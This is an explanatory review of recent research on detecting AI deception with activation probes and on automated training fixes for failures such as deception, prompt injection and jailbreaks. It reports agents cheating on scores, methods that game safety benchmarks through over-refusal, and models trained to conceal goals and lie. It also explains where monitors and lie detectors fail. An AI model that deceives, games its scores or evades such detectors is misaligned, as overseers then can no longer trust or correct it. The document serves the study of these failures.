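The researchers attribute the drop to the professor's view being more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. It is also the only one of the three that might reasonably change someone's mind. A person who couldn't solve the problem would be sensible to trust a professor, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this one is right only half the time. So the drop may partly reflect ordinary trust in an expert. That is still a problem for oversight, which aims to find out what the model knows when people's beliefs may be wrong.

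The next test avoids this problem by using PolitiFact statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the question was whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly tracked political leaning, as it should. But nearly every method still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy when the question was whether the statement was factually correct. Similarly, when the question was which online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

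These distractions were already in the data, and the prompts clearly stated what the researchers wanted. Easy-to-hard training had the same problem as the unsupervised methods, even though it used correct labels. Number comparisons include no political statements, so training a probe on them does not teach it to ignore political leaning.

### When the labels are unbalanced

There is good reason to expect CCS and PCA to fail on one-sided data. If every solution in the training set is correct, the texts that call a solution true are all accurate and the texts that call it false are all inaccurate. Subtracting each group's average to remove the effect of the final word should then also remove the difference between accurate and inaccurate texts.

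When Canavan and colleagues trained on GSM8K solutions that were all correct, both methods got significantly worse. The same reasoning applies when every solution is wrong, but in that case both did about as well as on balanced data, or better. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it. Someone who trained only on wrong solutions would have concluded that imbalance does no harm.

The problem was clearer with computer commands. Each example was a sequence of ten steps by an AI agent, which was either doing a system administrator's job or secretly downloading and running a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. Easy-to-hard training didn't use these unlabelled sequences, so their balance couldn't affect it. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter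 model, while CCS could reach 0.75 with the smaller model on balanced data.

Easy-to-hard training is therefore a promising option for rare threats, at least with a large enough model. The evidence comes from two models, one set of commands and one easy dataset, so it's hard to say how large the model needs to be.

*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the same work, notes that the unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced data, because of salient features such as length. The style of the commands may also be a shortcut, because a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones.

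### When some questions have no answer

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with claims about how a country ought to be governed, which should get middling scores.

Canavan and colleagues measured this with relative confidence, the share of the variation in all the scores that comes from variation within the mathematics scores. If G is the set of mathematics scores, P the set of political scores, and X an equal mixture of the two:

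relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Suppose the mathematics scores have a variance of 4 and both sets have the same average. If the political scores bunch together, with a variance of 0.5, relative confidence is 2/2.25, or about 0.89. If their variance is also 4, relative confidence is 0.5.

Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none reached a relative confidence of 0.6. They were about as confident on political claims as on mathematics. The prompting method marked every politically liberal claim as correct. CCS instead learned to separate mathematics from politics, which gives the two sets different averages and also lowers relative confidence.

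A probe trained with correct labels, and with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did well. So the model's activations contained the information it needed, but nothing in the training of methods without labels favored using that information.

### Ensembles and mixed training

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. First, they combined 128 or 256 probes, hoping that some of them tracked truth. They either took a vote across the probes or weighted each one by how well it did on the easy dataset. Second, they trained a single probe on both the CCS loss and the labelled easy examples, so that the easy examples would rule out irrelevant features.

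Both helped sometimes. Ensembles built with PCA were the only methods that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning on the PolitiFact statements. But they didn't avoid the distraction in the online comments, and no combination did well on all three kinds of test. Voting can't correct the error if most of the probes find the same wrong feature.

Mixing school mathematics with political claims is unrealistic, and CCS was able to separate the two subjects because they differ so much. The researchers didn't test any methods that finetune the model, or any form of weak-to-strong training. They suggest using a rough classifier to rebalance a one-sided dataset, but they haven't tried this, and a salient distraction could make it fail. The tests also gave the unsupervised probes an advantage, because the researchers used the true labels to choose which end of each probe meant "true".

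### Why nobody would notice

Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI agents are breaking the law in ways that people would miss. It trains an unsupervised probe on the agents' logs. The loss falls, and the probe divides the logs into two groups with high confidence. The same would happen if the probe were separating the logs by length, or by whether the agent agreed with its user.

The company could test the method on GSM8K, where it would probably do well. But that would be little evidence that it works on logs in which crime is rare, some cases have no clear legal answer, and other features stand out more. The company also couldn't check the results on those logs, because it has no correct labels. The collapse of ICM on Alpaca shows the difficulty on a small scale. Shrivastava and colleagues saw that accuracy had peaked at 75% only because they had the answers, and without them they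 couldn't have known when to stop.

Some checks need no labels. The company could add a professor's opinion to the logs at random and check whether the scores change with it, but this catches only distractions that somebody has thought of. It could also train many probes with different random starting values and see whether they agree. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with companies, the probes split into two groups, which would have been a warning. But when the prompt stated the expert's opinion outright, the probes agreed on the wrong feature.

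## Lie detectors that read a model's activations: accurate on one kind of lie, poor on another

Training on labelled lies avoids one weakness of the unsupervised probes, because the labels specify which feature the probe should detect. Researchers can easily make labelled lies by instructing a model to lie and recording its activations. Probes trained this way often score close to 1 on new lies of the same kind, but on other kinds they may do no better than guessing, or even rank honest answers as more suspicious than lies.

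Most of this research defines a lie as a statement that the model believes is false, so an honest mistake doesn't count. Researchers take a model's belief to be what it says consistently when it has no reason to lie. If two models both reply "I don't know" and only one is telling the truth, the text doesn't show which one is lying. The main reason to read the models' activations is that they might show this.

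### Training and scoring a linear probe

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers at every layer. If h is this list at one layer, a linear probe computes:

score = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w set how much each number in h counts, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training chooses w and b so that examples labelled as lies get high scores and the others get low ones. Researchers usually score a whole answer by averaging over its tokens, then choose a threshold above which the probe flags the answer. The model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds almost no computation.

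Many recent detectors are trained on instruction pairs, a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied to strategic deception in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's answer in two conversations, one that tells the model to pretend to be an honest person and one that tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. They discard the last five tokens, so an answer might stop at "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false. The remaining words of the answer are the same in both conversations, so the detector can only learn how the instruction changes the activations. The training data contains no lies that the model wrote itself.

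### What different training contrasts teach

Other probes are trained on true and false statements, or on the model's reply to a follow-up question such as "Did you lie?". With each kind of training data, the probe can learn a different feature that merely correlates with honesty. For example, a chat model that answers truthfully is usually also following its instructions, so a probe trained on its answers might detect obedience instead.

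To look for such shortcuts, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight earlier probes that differ mainly in their training data. The researchers had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first test, they placed each answer after the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, they placed both answers after the character's prompt, so the false answer was the one that complied with it.

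A third test separated telling the truth from following instructions more directly. The prompt asked the model to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training contrast | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks the format rule |
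|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes look about equally good in the first test. In the second, the two trained on prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive fall below chance. All four do very badly when the correct answer breaks the format rule.

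Von Klinski and colleagues developed the new probe in the last row, training it on simple true and false statements and on questions where the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly. They designed this data to separate truth from obedience, so the probe's perfect score in the third test is unsurprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence, because none of them appeared in training. But some shortcuts probably remain undiscovered. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for specific shortcuts, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

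These results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's belief, even if the model is playing a character. Someone who regards a character's lines as fiction might not want a detector to flag them.

### Liars' Bench

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on many kinds of lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets, written by four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. The table shows how well two instruction-pair probes ranked Llama's answers in six of the datasets. One is the benchmark's own probe, which reads layer 20. Al Zami and colleagues trained the other by the same method at layer 40, the middle of the model.

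| What the model does when it lies | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 1.00 | 0.972 |
| States false facts when the prompt encourages it | 0.95 | 0.971 |
| Conceals insider trading | 0.93 | 0.338 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.45 | 0.524 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.675 |
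| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.936 |

The seventh dataset comes from models trained to answer falsely when a trigger appears. On most of the datasets, the benchmark's instruction-pair probes performed close to chance when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall, but neither it nor a probe applied to the tested model's reply to a follow-up question could detect false denials of hazardous knowledge. Only a probe trained on the benchmark could detect them, so the activations contained a usable signal.

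Moving the probe from layer 20 to layer 40 seems to let it detect those denials, but makes it worse at detecting the insider-trading lies. Its AUROC of 0.936 also overstates how well it works. At the benchmark's threshold, it flagged none of the 139 lies. And because 125 of those lies were denials of knowledge, while most of the honest answers were not, flagging every denial would give an AUROC of 0.916.

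Some of the labels may also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports label noise in the benchmark's questions about hazardous subjects. It also presents evidence that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If they don't, a detector that misses their "lies" could be working properly.

### Sycophantic lies and scores below chance

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes transfer between different kinds of truth. They made five datasets of true and false statements, covering definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. To collect sycophantic lies, they asked a model a science question on its own, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to that answer.

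In a third kind of dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user expected false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies. They call these expectation-inverted lies.

On Llama 3.3 70B, every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any one of the five ordinary truth datasets also did well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Transfer in the other direction was also poor. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary datasets.

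The labels probably explain part of that 0.28. A probe that learned to treat true statements as lies would do well on the inverted dataset and rank ordinary statements backwards. But the labels can't explain all of it. If they did, probes trained on ordinary truth would score well below 0.5 on the inverted lies, but they don't.

Reversing a probe that scores far below 0.5 on one kind of lie can make it fail on another. The Liars' Bench probe that scored 0.12 on denials of hazardous knowledge scored 1.00 when the model lied about itself. Reversing it would change those scores to 0.88 and 0. An overseer would have to know which kind of lie to expect before deciding whether to reverse the probe.

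Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same reversal with another model, Mistral Small 3.1, and different training data. On the denials of hazardous knowledge, their basic probe scored 0.14 at one depth in the model and 0.13 at another. They call this "anti-transfer" and suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to direct fabrications.

A simpler possibility is that the probes responded to the wording of a denial. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on Llama's answers to the same questions, and about one in 40 had an AUROC above 0.926. Reversing a direction reverses its ranking of the answers, so about as many should score below 0.074. When almost all the lies share a phrase that most of the honest answers lack, even a direction unrelated to lying can get an extreme score.

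A model's training also affects how well probes transfer. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on four of the ordinary truth datasets scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in Llama 70B before chat training, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Developers may therefore need to retest a detector after a model's final training.

### Changing the topic and changing the format

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tests whether a lie-detecting probe trained on one subject works on others, using Qwen2.5-1.5B and 12 facts each from geography, science and history. The prompt for lies set up a fiction game in which the model had to say something false, while the prompt for honest answers was a short, direct question. A probe trained on any one subject scored a perfect 1.0 on both of the others.

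The test used new topics but kept the same format as the training data. As Nyoma acknowledges, a probe that only recognised the fiction game would also have scored 1.0 on every subject. The test does rule out a less likely problem, that the probe had only memorised facts about capital cities.

Nyoma then tested a different format, a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The table compares the results with those for other changes.

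| What changed between training and test | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Subject | 1.0 |
| Language, from English to four others | 1.0 |
| Model family | 0.933 |
| Role-play to bluffing game, or the reverse | 0.873 |
| Both the game and the model family | 0.821 |

The probes kept much of their accuracy in the new game, so they must have learned more than the original game's wording. But both games instruct the model to deceive and use longer prompts than the honest questions. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, transfer between languages was unaffected, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. The original result may have depended on length, or the padding itself may have caused the failure, since it affected Phi-3 unusually strongly.

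Natarajan and colleagues provide broader evidence that topic matters less than format. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the set of facts explained 2.5%. New facts are therefore an easy test for a probe, and a harder one would change why the model lies, for example to please a user instead of to follow an instruction.

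### One general detector or several specialised ones

Ying and colleagues recommend training probes on as many kinds of lie as possible. A single probe trained on all their datasets did about as well on each as a probe trained on that dataset alone. So one direction can separate truth from lies across all these kinds, even though training on only one kind doesn't find it.

But the joint probe had been trained on examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its results are good evidence that a general direction exists, but not that the probe would catch an unfamiliar kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may evade even a broadly trained detector. They also found that the geometry of two probes predicts transfer between them almost perfectly, but predicting transfer to a new kind of lie this way requires a probe already trained on it.

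Natarajan and colleagues instead recommend matching detectors to particular kinds of deception. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds, including concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, along with pairs that varied the general wording. They then tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

- The standard instruction pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689.
- The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032.
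- Choosing the best specialised probe separately for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108.

One of their examples shows why specialised probes might help. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and truthfully answers a question about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because honesty went against the role, but a probe trained with instructions about outright lies did not flag it.

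The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers used the test labels to choose each probe. Luck can't explain the whole gain, since a probe chosen on half of a dataset was also the best of the 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The researchers also generated new datasets for each kind of deception, so that they knew in advance which probe should fit. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of 16 datasets, but was among the top three on only 8.

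The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Natarajan and colleagues' general probe used one pair of instructions and was not trained on every kind of lie, so its small gain is weak evidence about joint training. Their specialised probes are conditional techniques, which work when the overseer knows what kind of deception to expect. Joint training removes the need to choose a probe, but someone still has to collect examples of each kind of lie.

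Holding out a whole kind of lie gives a better test of joint training. On six sets of Llama's answers, Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe trained on one set averaged 0.732 on the other five, while a probe trained on five averaged 0.850 on the sixth. But when Moustafa and colleagues trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, mixing all three was never the best choice for any of their four test datasets. That experiment used only 1,000 examples from one source, so the mixture may not have been varied enough.

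The largest attempt at variety so far is FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used it to train several kinds of probe. In most transcripts, the model answers a follow-up question about whether its earlier answer was accurate. The earlier answer and the reply may each be true or false, so a probe can't identify a lie from either one alone. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length.

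The probes were trained mainly on lies that can be identified from the transcript alone, then tested on lies that can't. In one test, models denied having a hidden goal, and the denial was false only if the model had that goal. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. In another test, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions, and every probe scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

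This is the strongest evidence that broad training can transfer to a new kind of lie. But in the test of hidden goals, the probes offered little advantage over a much simpler method. For the simpler method, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of their best probes.

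They also trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers. It caught only 2% when the prompt said that the user had a free account, a condition under which the model behaved normally. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is serving free users. If so, testing a model in its ordinary role could miss a goal that appears only in another role.

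### Finding a direction that transfers

Another approach is to find a better direction in the activations instead of collecting more lies to train on. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play deception in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

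They then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. Using labelled examples of the new lies, they searched for small sets of components that would work better. With only those components, the same role-play training gave 0.929 and 0.832. The activations therefore contained information that could be used to detect the new lies, but ordinary training had relied on components that didn't transfer.

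To find useful components without those labels, a language model read the examples at the two extremes of each component and rated how general the contrast between them was. Training on the 19 top-rated components raised the scores to 0.881 and 0.662. This closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. Both results come from one model and one training set.

Al Zami and colleagues used no labelled lies. They had models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They then subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from those for the deceptive ones to get a persona direction. On Llama, this direction averaged 0.916 across kinds of lie, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single kind. It also did better than such probes on Mistral and Gemma but worse on Qwen, even after a new prompt made Qwen play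 the characters more reliably.

The persona direction also responded to wording. Among the answers about hazardous knowledge, 78 lies and 112 honest replies were exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On these it scored 0.721, and random directions scored as high as 0.733.

Al Zami and colleagues addressed this problem by building a knowledge direction from questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. The direction scored 0.793 on these identical replies. It also beat the random range on Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so the direction may partly reflect what the questions were about.

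Even where the detectors were better at ranking lies above honest answers, they did not flag lies reliably. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested this way caught at least half of the lies on any of the four models.

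## Fixing a safety failure on one benchmark or on several

A developer who catches a model lying will want to train it to stop. Public benchmarks measure lying and many other safety failures, so the developer can easily tell whether the training has raised the model's score on a benchmark. It is harder to tell whether the training has fixed the failure or only improved the model's behaviour on that benchmark.

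In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to fix ten alignment failures. When the agents tuned on several benchmarks for the same failure, their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen. When they tuned on only one, most of the gains disappeared on other benchmarks.

### Ten failures and their benchmarks

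The failures include deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks (a user disguises a harmful request to get past a model's safety training) and prompt injection (a model obeys instructions someone has hidden in the data it is processing). For each failure, the researchers chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They also chose three to five tuning benchmarks, some of them separate parts of one larger benchmark, and hid one more benchmark from the agents.

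Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single GPU and got back its scores. The agents knew which benchmarks they were tuning on but never saw the test questions, and they could not use a stronger model to write training data. They also had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which prevented them from recovering individual labels the way agents had in the earlier weak-to-strong search. Chen and colleagues still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score. None of the 39 became a reported method.

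The agents' best method for reducing deception trained Gemma 2 2B to give the same answer to a question whether or not the user applied pressure, such as by offering a $200 tip for the answer they wanted to hear. In some training examples, the model had to continue a text that contained a false statement, such as the wrong capital of a country, and correct it. Other examples used the same text with the true statement, and the model had to carry on from it. Without the true versions, the model might have learned to contradict whatever it read.

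### The closed fraction and the geometric mean

Chen and colleagues measure success on each benchmark by the closed fraction, the share of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If training raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8, the closed fraction of the gap to a perfect score is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. PGR is similar, but its ceiling is the score of a fully trained model.

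A method's overall score is the geometric mean of its closed fractions. For three benchmarks, this means multiplying the three fractions and taking the cube root. If any fraction is zero or negative, the overall score is zero. Here are three imaginary methods:

| Closed fractions on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.90, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
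| 0.90, 0.30, −0.05 | 0.38 | 0 |

The first method is the only one that helps substantially on every benchmark. The ordinary average ranks it last, but the geometric mean ranks it first. An agent scored by the geometric mean therefore can't get a good score by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

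### The hidden benchmarks, the audits and the larger models

The agents made progress on all ten failures, though much more on some than on others.

| Failure | Gap closed on tuning benchmarks | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Text adventures where reward conflicts with ethics |
| Deception | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
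| Jailbreaks | 67% | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a tuning benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries for consistency |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False assumptions over several turns |

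For every failure, the method with the best tuning score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted when the researchers applied the agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

They also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model audits another. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, invents a new scenario meant to provoke the failure and talks to the model for one, three or five turns. A judge, also Sonnet 4.6, rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

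The Petri audits are a cleaner test than the results on larger models. To choose a method for both, the researchers took the methods with the best tuning scores and picked whichever did best on the hidden benchmark. They didn't use Petri to choose the method, but the results on larger models use the same hidden benchmarks as the selection. The selection doesn't affect the finding that all ten top methods improved on the hidden benchmark, because the researchers chose those ten by tuning score alone.

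The agents also did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to write down each idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. This comparison uses the tuning benchmarks, and the agents could try about 150 methods while the researchers could not revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

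### Tuning on a single benchmark

To find out whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents tune on just one prompt-injection benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. They then tested the team's best method on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection (used for tuning) | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 2.0% |
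| InjecAgent | 69.4% |

Tensor Trust contains attacks from an online game in which players try to make a model reveal a secret (extraction) or grant access it should refuse (hijacking). The new method barely helped against hijacking and made the model more vulnerable to extraction. The method would have scored zero in the main experiment, which counted all three of the first benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the method was specific to the surface features of one benchmark. Their result on InjecAgent, which they chart but don't discuss, makes this less clear. InjecAgent tests an agent that uses tools, so it looks quite different from the tuning benchmark, yet the method did almost as well on it.

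One possible explanation is that the attacks in Open Prompt Injection and InjecAgent are instructions hidden in material the model is supposed to process, while a Tensor Trust attacker addresses the model directly. If the method taught the model to ignore instructions in data, it would be a technique that works against one kind of attack, not simply one overfitted to particular benchmarks. This is only a guess based on one method and four scores, and testing it would take new attacks of both kinds.

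InjecAgent was also the hidden benchmark for prompt injection in the main experiment. A researcher who tuned on Open Prompt Injection and checked only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method generalised well. So success on one hidden benchmark is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. The evidence for the methods in the main experiment is stronger, because they also had to improve on every tuning benchmark.

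The researchers repeated the experiment on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, Phi-4-mini, each with a different benchmark. Together, they trained and scored 453 methods. The figures below are for the best method of the median agent in each team.

| Tuning benchmark | Gap closed on that benchmark |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
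| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Chen and colleagues then tested each team's winning method on three scores that the team had not tuned on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change from the untrained model was at most 0.03 in either direction for all three teams. One of the three scores rose and two fell.

In the main experiment, agents worked on the same model but tuned on both HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench. Their best method did improve the model's results on StrongREJECT, which was hidden from them. That team had five agents instead of eight, so a larger search can't explain its success.

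The single-benchmark teams' agents never saw the test questions, so memorised answers can't explain their scores either. But a benchmark tends to have its own style of attack and way of grading replies, and a method can exploit one of these without making the model safer in general. The amount of transfer also varied with the benchmark, and Chen and colleagues say this variation is hard to predict. They recommend tuning on as many benchmarks as possible.

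### Refusing more as a way to score higher

A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing almost everything. HarmBench and StrongREJECT contain only harmful requests, so a model that never answered would score perfectly on both. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and the researchers rejected methods that caused too much of it.

The rejected methods had much better scores than the accepted ones. They closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods, and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 43.1%. One method left the model answering only 6% of harmless prompts, when the minimum allowed was 58%. Without this check, the agents would probably have chosen such methods.

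Over-refusal also makes it harder to conclude that the jailbreak methods did not transfer. Chen and colleagues explain in a caption that one of the three untuned scores is the share of harmless prompts the model answers. For two of the teams, another is a "joint score" from JailbreakBench, which may also count harmless prompts. If a method made the model refuse slightly more of everything, its score on the remaining benchmark would rise and these two could fall. That matches the reported pattern of one rise and two falls. The HarmBench and StrongREJECT teams' methods could therefore have added some real resistance to new jailbreaks despite their near-zero averages, while making the model less helpful with harmless requests.

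This can't fully explain the result for the JailbreakBench team. The three scores the team didn't tune for were HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the share of harmless prompts answered. Two of the three fell, so the score on at least one of the harmful-request tests, HarmBench or StrongREJECT, must have fallen.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides independent evidence that safety training can cause over-refusal. Its method finds the prompts most likely to jailbreak a model and trains the model on its own safe replies to them. Training on these prompts alone made two Llama models refuse harmless requests too often. Mixing in an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks reduced this over-refusal.

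Adding more safety benchmarks doesn't necessarily help, because refusal can raise the score on all of them. Chen and colleagues saw this when they had agents work on ten kinds of harm at once, using two larger models and Petri audits as the tuning score. Many of the ten had little room for improvement, so an ordinary geometric mean would often have been zero. The researchers instead used:

score = (share of the ten that improved) × (geometric mean over those that improved)

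A method that closed half the gap on one of the ten kinds of harm and did nothing for the other nine would score 0.05 (0.1 × 0.5). The best accepted method for GLM-4-32B, the smaller of the two models, scored 0.216. A method that did better on nine of the ten kinds of harm had the highest score of all, 0.480, but the researchers rejected it for over-refusal. Over-refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections for GLM-4-32B and 84 of the 90 for Qwen2.5-72B.

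The trade-off was therefore mainly between safety and helpfulness, and much less between different kinds of harm. Detecting it requires scoring the model on harmless requests too, no matter how many harmful ones the benchmarks contain.

### Higher benchmark scores without safer audits

If the tuning score measured safety well, the methods with the highest scores should also do best in the audits. Chen and colleagues checked this for deception and prompt injection. They ranked the accepted methods with positive scores and audited four from different parts of each ranking, with 100 conversations per method. Lower audit scores indicate safer behavior.

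| Method, ranked by tuning score | Deception audit | Prompt-injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. The top deception method did no better than the median one, within the margin of error. A deception method near the bottom had a slightly positive tuning score but made the model significantly worse than no training.

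The researchers offer three possible explanations:

- **The benchmarks have run out of useful signal.** Once a method does reasonably well on them, further gains may have little to do with what the audit measures.
- **The models or the training runs are too small.** A model of this size may be unable to become much safer without losing other abilities, and half an hour of training limits what a method can do.
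- **Progress is steady but logarithmic.** Each doubling of the tuning score might bring the same improvement in the audit. Going from 5% to 40% takes three doublings, while going from 40% to 80% takes only one, so the curve would look flat near the top.

The results from four methods for each of two failures don't show which explanation is right. Auditing many more methods would test the logarithmic explanation, and repeating the search with extra benchmarks or larger models would test the other two.

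The top prompt-injection and deception methods closed similar shares of the gap on their tuning benchmarks, 79% and 82%, but their audit scores were 2.1 and 5.7, where 1 is the best possible score. The prompt-injection method covered about 86% of the distance from the untrained model's audit score to 1, while the deception method covered only about 28%. The steps on the audit scale may not be equal, but the difference is large enough to show that closing about 80% of the gap on a tuning benchmark can come with very different audit improvements for different failures.

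Benchmark scores also failed to predict audit results when Chen and colleagues reran two searches and allowed only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. For sycophancy, the new winner closed 34% of the gap on the tuning benchmarks, compared with 23% for the ordinary search's winner, but did worse in the audit. For power seeking, both winners closed 41% of the gap on the benchmarks, but the new one was much safer in the audit.

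### How far the positive result extends

The researchers chose hidden benchmarks that involve the same mechanism as the tuning benchmarks. For example, a model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies because it was told to, so they tested the deception methods only on lying under pressure. This is a sensible way to check whether a fix works in new settings, but the results don't show that the agents fixed deception in general, and probes for one kind of lie often fail on another. The Petri audits don't test other mechanisms either, because their instructions target the same one. For power seeking and privacy, the hidden benchmark was a separate part of one that the agents had tuned on, which makes the test even easier.

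Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they can test a fix with a benchmark instead of relying on a person's judgement. They contrast this with the research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, where serious errors can go unnoticed. The contrast is fair, but people still have to choose the benchmarks. The teams that used a single benchmark also got objective scores, and those scores didn't show that their methods would fail elsewhere.

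The gains may also have been larger because, for each failure, the researchers picked the model with the most room to improve. The larger models in the transfer tests had at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models have.

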